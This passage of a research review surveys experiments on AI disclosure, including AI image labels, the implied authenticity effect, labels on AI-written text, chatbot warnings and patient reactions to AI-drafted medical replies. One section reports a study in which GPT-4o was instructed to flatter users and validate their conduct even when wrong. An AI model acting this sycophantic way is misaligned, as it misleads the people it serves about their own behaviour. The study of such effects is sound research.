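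Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. It did so when advisers could build reputations and advisees received feedback (Koch and Schmidt), when advisees could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first (Sah). Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, nobody can prove that a high guess about a jar of coins was dishonest. Cain and Banker think most professional bias is similarly hard to prove, and often unintentional.

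Cain is defending his own experiments here, but Deck and Tracy's results fit his explanation, since their experts could also blame an honest mistake. The dot experiments fit less well, because those advisers knew the exact number and disclosure still made their advice worse when they couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. They were also anonymous and dealt with each advisee only once, so the risk of consequences may matter more than whether the adviser knows the truth.

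AI errors vary in the same way. Anyone can check whether a court case exists, so a lawyer who cites an AI-invented case has little excuse. A consultant can much more easily pass off a poor judgement in an AI-assisted report as a reasonable opinion.

### What carries over to AI use

An adviser with a conflict of interest gains by misleading the client, whereas someone who uses AI to write a report mostly gains by saving effort and usually still wants the report to be right. This removes the motive for strategic exaggeration, because an analyst whose client distrusts AI gains nothing by adding errors. Moral licensing could still make the analyst less careful, since checking is tedious and disclosing AI use may seem to pass that job to the reader.

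*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT use in consulting firms as an agency problem, in which one person depends on another's work without seeing how it was done. A client can learn from a declaration that the consultant used AI, but not how carefully the consultant checked the result, and can't reliably infer this from the quality of the work. *AI Workslop* (2026), a paper on workplace ethics, argues that hollow AI-generated work can shift burdens onto its recipients, but that such work does not prove the sender withheld effort.

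The type of disclosure affects who might become less careful. Authors who declare that they used AI may stop checking their work because they have warned the reader. When authors instead certify that they have checked the work, as some courts require of lawyers, readers may trust the certificate and not check for themselves.

### Authors who leave the checking to readers

There appears to be no direct test from 2025 or 2026 of whether people check AI output for errors less carefully when they have to declare it. The closest evidence is on effort in making images, from *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, in which Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues had people create pictures with an AI image generator under different disclosure conditions. When participants expected a lay audience to learn about the AI, their prompts contained 31.9% fewer words and they reported 13.9% less effort, according to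 Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026). With an expert jury, the effects were small and not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the drop in effort to a fear that viewers would not recognise the creator's contribution. This differs from moral licensing, in which people relax because they feel they have already behaved well, but it could still lead to careless work. A writer who expects no credit for an AI-assisted article may see little point in polishing it, though fear of blame for a mistake could make the writer more careful.

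An earlier part of the study comes closer to testing this. Design students made one image assuming viewers would not learn that AI was used, then another assuming they would. Jussupow and colleagues report in the appendix that ten students tried to avoid AI errors in the first image, while none did in the second and four deliberately drew attention to AI's flaws. Every student worked in the same order, however, so tiredness or a wish to try something new could explain part of the change. The result also may not apply to work such as medical leaflets, where a wrong dose is a mistake and can't be an artistic choice, as a staircase that leads nowhere might be in an image.

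Licensing could leave the office that buys reports worse off even if its staff become more careful. An AI report that the staff don't check has a 5% chance of error and an expected loss of 50 euros. Suppose that a labelling rule leads suppliers to stop checking, and the error rate rises to 10%. If the staff respond with a 30-euro check that catches 60% of errors, each AI report costs them 30 euros for the check and an expected 40 euros for the remaining errors. The total is 70 euros, 20 more than before the rule. The check would have to catch 80% of errors for the office to break even.

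Suppliers' tendency to react this way may depend on how much choice they have about using AI. If Sah and Loewenstein are right that people need an excuse for licensing, it should be more common among employees whose firm makes them use AI than among people who choose to use it. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

A rule can also let authors avoid disclosure by doing better work, as the European exception for reviewed text does. This resembles the choice that improved advice in the dot experiment. But Cain warns that disclosure rules can encourage people to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them. A publisher might claim the exception after a cursory review, and readers would have no way to tell.

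### Readers who take a certificate as a guarantee

There also seem to be no direct tests of whether readers treat a verification certificate as a guarantee. Related experiments suggest that they might. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, as if a missing label were evidence for the claim. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a conflict could make a blogger seem more expert and therefore more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A signed statement that the work is correct could plausibly raise a writer's standing more than disclosing a conflict does.

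Relying on a certificate is often sensible, though. If only 1% of certified reports are wrong, the office expects to lose 10 euros on each one it leaves unchecked, which is less than the 30 euros a check would cost. But if signers grow careless and the error rate returns to 5%, staff who have stopped checking will have no early sign of the change, because the certificate will look the same. They could protect themselves by continuing to check a few certified reports at random.

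Social pressure could also discourage checking, although this is an extrapolation from the lottery experiments. It should hardly affect someone reading a labelled news article alone, since the writer will never know whether the reader looked for another source. It is more likely when a doctor tells a patient in person that AI drafted the treatment plan and that the doctor has checked it, because the patient would have to question the doctor's word in person to ask for a second opinion.

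## Do AI labels help people tell true content from false?

A disclosure rule could protect readers who use AI labels to decide what to believe, even if it makes some authors careless. Testing this requires both true and false claims, some illustrated with AI images and others with human-made ones.

### An experiment with four kinds of post

*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, covers all four combinations. It was published in April 2026 and has the same main results as its preprint, *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*.

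The researchers showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 simulated social media posts, six of each kind, and asked whether they believed each claim. One post used a human-made photograph to support a false claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. Another used an AI image to illustrate the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday*.

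A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third group saw the label on only two-thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on a third of the human-made images.

The results mostly fit the idea that people took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. If labels had instead prompted people to think harder about every post, or even just the labelled ones, their judgement would have improved.

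| Kind of post | Change in correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI images when the image had a label, and 82.1% when it didn't. The researchers do not give the other changes as percentages, so the table's figures for them are estimates based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. The two falls are still statistically significant.

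Labels cut belief in false claims with AI images from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about a sixth. Across all posts, however, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with sensitivity (d') falling from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. A study that tested only false claims with AI images would have missed this decline and reported a modest success.

That fall was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the 0.41 combines the group with correct labels and the group with faulty ones. The result is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, but better evidence that they don't help much, since a substantial improvement would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

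Overall response bias did not change because two opposite shifts roughly cancelled out. People became more inclined to reject claims with AI images and, at least when the claims were false, more inclined to accept claims with human-made images.

The experiment was also a hard test for labels, because half the claims in each group of images were true. A label therefore carried no information about whether a claim was true, and could help only by making people think harder. If AI images on a real platform usually accompanied false claims, distrusting posts with those images would often be right. Based on the estimates in the table, labels would improve people's judgements of posts with AI images only if at least two thirds of those posts were false. That would be true of a network of accounts spreading fabricated riot pictures, but not of a magazine that illustrates accurate articles with AI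 artwork.

The loss of belief in true claims may matter little for now, because news organisations seldom illustrate stories with realistic AI images. The researchers had trouble finding real examples of this and had to make most of them by rewriting the captions of false posts. Some participants may reasonably have wondered why a genuine news story would use an AI image.

Many people doubted the labels but continued to follow them, even when a third were wrong. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% thought they had seen an AI image without a label, and 48.9% thought they had seen a label on a human-made image. The question itself may have suggested these mistakes to them.

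### The implied authenticity effect

When some items carry an AI label, those without one can seem more genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from fact-checking research, in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect.

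Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), looked for a similar effect with AI images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

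A label lowered this rating by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other posts raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The implied truth effect in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments was relatively larger, at about a third of the effect of the warnings.

The increase may have been reasonable. Half of the 12 images involved AI, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones did, so a missing label was evidence that an image was genuine. Someone who knew these proportions should have raised the probability that an unlabelled image was genuine from 50% to 67%. The participants didn't know them and could also judge the images by eye, but an average rise of two percentage points doesn't look like an overreaction.

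The effect was statistically significant for genuine photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). If this difference is real, labels mostly made people more confident about events that had happened. But the experiment was too small to establish that the two effects differ.

The size of the spillover also affects how many AI images a platform has to label before the labels do more good than harm. If each label lowered belief in an AI image by 0.091, and labelling raised belief in each unlabelled AI image by 0.019, labels would reduce total belief in AI images if they covered more than about 17% of them. This assumes that the spillover is the same at any level of coverage, although people might trust unlabelled images more if they thought the platform labelled nearly everything. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that even a small effect could do considerable harm across a large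 platform.

The calculation also leaves out genuine photographs with false captions, which people may find more credible because they have no AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not test for this because all their human-made photographs showed real events. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did include false claims with human-made images, and people believed more of these claims when other posts had labels.

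The strength of the effect varies across other experiments. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some AI images carried labels, participants saw unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found both side effects in a much smaller sample.

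By contrast, *It Works When It Works*, which also tested political images, found an implied authenticity effect close to zero. It attributes this to two opposite effects of labels that almost cancelled out in the experiment. Someone who has seen a labelled image may assume that AI did not make the next one if it has no label. But the label also reminds them that AI images are common, which makes them more suspicious of everything that follows.

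If this explanation is right, the net effect will depend on the setting. People may find a missing label reassuring on a platform that advertises a strict labelling policy, but the extra suspicion may be stronger where they regularly notice unlabelled AI images.

One possible remedy is to label reliable items as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the implied truth effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some true headlines, and they suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. Such a label would show whether someone had checked an item's origin, but a human-made photograph could still have a false caption.

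### Should a label describe the process or the harm?

Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how an item was made, while harm labels warn that it may mislead people. The European rules require process labels, although much of the political support for the rules comes from fear of deception.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels in a small banner below the picture.

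In the first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and the AI label was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead had the largest effect, at 0.34 standard deviations.

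The AI label alone did not significantly change how willing people said they were to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. The other labels made people less willing to share it in the first experiment. An AI label may therefore be too weak to slow the spread of false images.

Every post in both experiments was misleading, so the results that seem to favour harm labels come from warnings that were always correct. A platform using the same warning would have to find out which posts are misleading. Software can sometimes detect AI generation from a watermark, but deciding whether a caption is false usually takes a fact-checker. Labelling all AI images "Misleading" would avoid this work, but it would mislead people about the accurate ones.

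A process label is easier to apply correctly, but people infer more from it than it states. When Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how much the label had helped them understand whether the content was true or false, participants said, on average, that even the plain AI label had helped at least somewhat.

In Germany, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the process and harm labels lowered perceived authenticity by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. However, both labels disclosed in smaller text under the heading that the post contained AI-generated media, and the harm label only added a warning that it might be misleading. The comparison therefore shows that the warning added little once people knew that AI had made the picture, but not how a warning would have performed without that information.

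### Labels on written content

AI labels affect what people think of written content, even though text, unlike a picture, doesn't depend on a camera for its credibility. But labels apparently don't always change what people conclude from the text.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults in 2024. Participants came from a random sample of addresses, which makes the survey more representative than most studies of labels. Participants read an article about universal basic income that was designed to look like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

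The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. It did not change how likely they were to support the policy or how much they worried about misinformation in online news.

Before reading the article, half the participants received a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. This weakened the label's effect, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not received the explanation and by 0.08 among those who had. Part of the effect may therefore have come from unfamiliarity. If so, the effect could shrink as people get used to AI-written news, whether or not that news becomes more accurate.

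Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

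On average, the arguments raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the arguments' effect. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed that AI was the author.

Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is just as sound when AI writes it. Readers who were told that AI wrote a message and still found its evidence convincing may therefore have judged well, rather than ignored a useful warning. To test whether labels protect people from bad arguments, the study would also have needed to include some.

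Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found that the label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. The labels' wording may explain the difference, because an "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than ChatGPT did to many Britons in 2024. In both studies, an AI label had no detectable effect on support for a policy.

Labels on text can also make it harder for people to tell true content from false. In spring 2024, researchers in China asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that scientists had debunked. The researchers randomly chose some posts to carry a red notice at the top saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated.

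The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised the credibility of the false ones. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that a test group found believable and false posts that it did not, so both changes moved ratings towards the middle of the scale. The notice may have made people less sure of their first impressions, which were mostly right. The study used only eight posts, so the result could depend heavily on which posts were chosen.

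### Why the studies seem to disagree

Labels looked useful in some of these experiments and harmful in others, and a few found almost no effect. The results differ in large part because the researchers labeled different things and asked people to make different judgments.

| Study | What carried an AI label | What people judged | Would less belief be an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | The post's claim | Yes |
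| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI images that fact-checkers had examined | Whether the event took place | Usually |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI images with true and false claims | The post's claim | Only when the claim was false |
| Wang and colleagues | An article on a real policy proposal | The article's accuracy | Probably not |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments with any errors corrected | Support for the policy | Unclear |

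Wittenberg and colleagues, like Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images. Only Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in the later experiment, also tested how the same labels affected true claims and posts with human-made images. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their study and call for research on content that is not misleading.

Research on deepfake videos shows the same problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both fake and authentic videos, because viewers could not reliably tell them apart.

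Studies that label both true and false items tend to find that belief falls in both. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found this with news headlines in 2024. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people assumed that AI had written the whole story by itself. If readers assume this, a journalist who used AI to tidy up a headline may lose as much credibility as a website that publishes unchecked AI articles.

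Design does not explain every difference. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were true, while *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that they lowered belief in political posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Fan Li and Ya Yang that included accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. In most studies, the effects are small enough that a different set of posts or a less noticeable label could make them disappear. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted they had not noticed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post.

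As in other disclosure studies, participants probably noticed the labels more than they would in ordinary life, where they may spend only a few seconds on each post in a feed. But people who see labels every day might learn what they mean, and a ten-minute experiment is too short to test that.

### What the labels do achieve

AI labels tell people how content was made. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated the AI label 0.65 standard deviations higher than the "Misleading" label for helping them understand how content was created. *It Works When It Works* also found that labels made people think humans had contributed less to an image. The labels had this effect even on images that AI had not made, so a label applied by mistake would mislead people about an image's origin.

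In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media platforms, and 13.5% did not. Some may want labels because they want to support human artists or dislike AI images, and labels can serve these people without improving anyone's judgement.

Many people want to use labels to judge what is real, but labels serve this purpose badly. Before the survey, the researchers held five focus groups with 18 people. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Others hoped that labels would protect elderly relatives from deception. A relative who relied on labels would be safer from fabricated pictures, but might also trust a genuine photograph with a false caption because it has no label.

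The researchers recommend that platforms explain that an AI label indicates an image's origin, not whether the claim is true. They told their own participants only that the platform labelled images that AI might have generated. No one has tested whether a fuller explanation would prevent the side effects.

Labels are most useful when a claim depends on the picture. In May 2023, an AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused a dip in the stock market. Investors mainly needed to know that the picture was not evidence of an explosion, and a label would have made that clear. If a newspaper had instead illustrated an accurate report of a real explosion with an AI image, the same label would not have helped investors judge whether the report was true, and some would probably have believed it less.

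## Do notices on chatbots and AI advice change how far people follow it?

People who open a chatbot usually already know that it is a machine, whereas viewers often learn from a label that a picture is AI-generated. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a notice still helps chatbot users resist bad advice. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives, such as one in which they had excluded someone. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

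A control group saw no notice during the eight-turn chat. The other three groups each saw a different banner above the chat throughout. The first read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second also identified the chatbot as AI, with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third had the same warning, plus a statement that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and their agreement that they should apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

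The table gives each banner's effect relative to no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Below 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Below 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
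| Perceived objectivity | Below 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Below 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain notice had no measurable effect on any outcome. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly changed what people thought of their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it. The warnings also did not make people feel less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which would explain why people could trust the chatbot less and still believe they had done nothing wrong.

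### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a notice has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was d = 0.15. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the whole confidence interval for its benefit was below 0.15.

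Only two of the six results in the last two rows clearly pass that test, and they show that neither the plain notice nor the strongest warning meaningfully increased willingness to make amends. The result for the plain notice's effect on people's belief that they were in the right is borderline, and the intervals for the other three results extend to between 0.17 and 0.20. The experiment therefore rules out large benefits from any of the banners, but the two warnings may have had a small benefit.

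We also can't tell how much of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. Earlier experiments had found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict than chatbots that don't flatter. A warning that lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations would have undone more than half of the flattery's effect if flattery had raised that belief by 0.15, but less than a fifth if flattery had raised it by 0.5.

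Nobody judged who was at fault in these conflicts either. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a warning that made them doubt this would have made their judgement worse. The experiment measures how much the chatbot influenced people, not whether they relied on it appropriately.

People in the control group almost certainly knew they were talking to a machine. One survey question even referred to "the AI chatbot's responses". The plain notice therefore added little information, and the result may not apply to people who mistake a chatbot for a person, or to children, for whom California requires companion chatbots to repeat such a notice every three hours.

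### Do disclaimers help when some of the advice is wrong?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that can distinguish better judgement from a general loss of trust. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. They received good and bad advice equally often.

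One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw each piece of advice with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw the advice with highlights on the words the model was least certain about. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what the advice implied.

The table below shows how people responded on the logic questions when their first answers differed from the AI's. The sensitivity figures are calculated from the other two columns.

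| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The disclaimer reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, which is what defenders of disclosure hope for. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the rate at which people followed correct advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implicit answers also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they seem to have discouraged people from following correct advice too, and neither significantly improved the ratio.

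The disclaimer's success is encouraging but tentative. It comes from only two logic questions and is the only significant improvement among the 12 comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues report. With that many comparisons, one could easily be statistically significant by chance. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers.

The disclaimer also didn't help people estimate the contents of the jars. If we count only those who adopted the AI's number almost exactly, the disclaimer cut reliance on bad estimates from 32% to 21%. Reliance on good estimates fell from 47% to 39%, but that drop was not significant. One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that people can check a logical argument by rereading the question, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, so a reminder to verify is of little use there.

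People were also poor at noticing their own mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they did so correctly. The disclaimer group did somewhat better, since their confidence rose less when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice. But they saw the disclaimer only four times, too few for banner blindness to develop.

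### Warnings to people who are already wary

Medical students seem to need less persuading to doubt a chatbot. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

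Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title overstates this result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students also rarely followed the advice, so there was little overreliance for a warning to prevent. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made every case ambiguous, so neither accepting nor rejecting the advice was clearly a mistake.

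In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to how people use chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline, a hospital or an employer. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This conclusion rests on only a few experiments, including those by Kıyak and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, so the review adds little independent evidence. Most of the 18 studies used simulated tasks, since studies of real customers using an organisation's chatbot are rare.

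The review is more useful for separating three things a warning might change: whether users suspect an answer is wrong (scepticism), whether they check it (verification), and whether they let it affect a decision (reliance). All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So if a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

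Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that does not fit the first of these explanations. A message about AI's unreliability made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings also changed people's opinion of the source more than they changed the conclusions people drew from it.

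Customers may also know that they are talking to AI and still be wrong about who is responsible for its answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, although the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. A notice that the chatbot was AI would not have told a customer whether to believe the chatbot or the rest of the site.

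Two further studies of disclaimers in high-stakes settings are too weak to settle much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, medicine or AI, with or without a disclaimer. In written comments, a few participants said they took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the passage more. Real warnings could have the same effect, but a handful of comments is weak evidence. None of the passages was deliberately wrong, and participants made no decisions. Their ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them are also poor evidence of its effect, because people who hadn't seen one gave an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw it in a banner at the top.

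Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 replies from a medical chatbot, of which the researchers judged ten accurate and five inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies about 2 points less on a seven-point scale. Even so, 36% thought it was accurate to tell someone with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration.

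The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 89% for those without. But the replies also differed in accuracy, tone and subject, and everyone saw them in the same order. Only one of the five inaccurate replies carried a disclaimer, so the study can't show whether disclaimers help people recognise bad advice.

### Does it matter whether medical advice comes from a doctor or from AI?

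People generally think less of medical advice when they believe AI was involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,280 people saw the same replies to patients' questions about topics such as quitting smoking. Each participant was told that the replies came from a doctor, from AI, or from AI supervised by a doctor. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered the advice's perceived reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, and the supervised-AI label lowered it by 0.29. In the second, both labels reduced people's willingness to follow the advice by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

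All the replies were ChatGPT drafts that a doctor had edited and checked, so the joint label was the truthful one. It made people less willing to follow sound advice, which would lead to underreliance if patients behaved as these participants said they would. However, participants were imagining themselves in someone else's position, and the labels did not affect how many saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice.

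A later experiment found that the stated source of health advice made less difference to whether people thought it should be followed than to how credible they found it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that identical advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In scenarios about cholesterol and chest pain, the advice's average credibility rating was 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Average ratings of whether the patient should follow it were 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 out of 4.

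Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered more. On the same four-point scale, advice that seemed intuitive scored 3.40 and advice that seemed counterintuitive scored 3.12, although the researchers considered both accurate. The AI labels lowered ratings by similar amounts for both. People were somewhat more reluctant to follow AI, but the experiment included no bad advice, so it couldn't test whether this reluctance helps people avoid it. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who couldn't say where the advice came from, so their results show how labels affect people who notice them.

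The label may also have less influence once people read the AI's advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a 2026 experiment with 642 participants, people chose AI advice for 27.4% of ethical dilemmas when they had to choose before reading any, and for 46.8% when they could read high-quality advice and knew its source.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested labels on both good and bad medical advice. Physicians sorted answers from GPT-3, which is much older than current models, into high and low accuracy. Without labels, people judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid, and were about equally inclined to follow both.

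In a further experiment, 100 people were split into three groups, each told that all the answers came from one source: a doctor, AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers less when the label correctly named AI than when it falsely named a doctor. For the low-accuracy answers, the label made no significant difference. Taken at face value, honest disclosure reduced trust only in the accurate advice. But with about 33 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that labels affect good and bad answers differently.

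Labels may affect experts as well. In the same study, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while another group who didn't know saw no significant difference. The physicians who sorted the AI answers by accuracy also knew their source, so they may have rated some accurate answers too low.

### What do patients think of AI-drafted messages?

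Some hospitals already use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients, who may have no reason to suspect it. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Respondents read replies to three imagined messages: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. The researchers independently varied who wrote each reply and who was named as its author, and some replies named no author.

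Respondents preferred the AI's replies to the doctors' by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, perhaps because the AI's were longer and more detailed. Naming AI as the author reduced satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with naming nobody, and by 0.13 compared with naming a human. Disclosure therefore offset about a third of the gain from AI drafting, and 78% of respondents were still satisfied when the reply named AI. The effect of disclosure did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the medical question.

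When the researchers asked people to choose among five disclosures, mostnamed as their favorite was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It doesn't mention AI or make clear how much of the message the doctor wrote. A hospital that chose its wording to keep patients satisfied might tell them very little about AI's role.

Doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so these results concern how people feel about accurate messages. Most of the medical studies have the same limit.

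| Study | Notice or label | Right and wrong advice to tell apart? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Doctor, AI or both | No, a doctor had checked it all | Perceived reliability, willingness to follow |
| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse, AI nurse or ChatGPT | No, even the surprising advice was accurate | Credibility, whether the patient should follow it |
| Cavalier and colleagues | AI, human or none | No, doctors had checked the AI's replies | Satisfaction |
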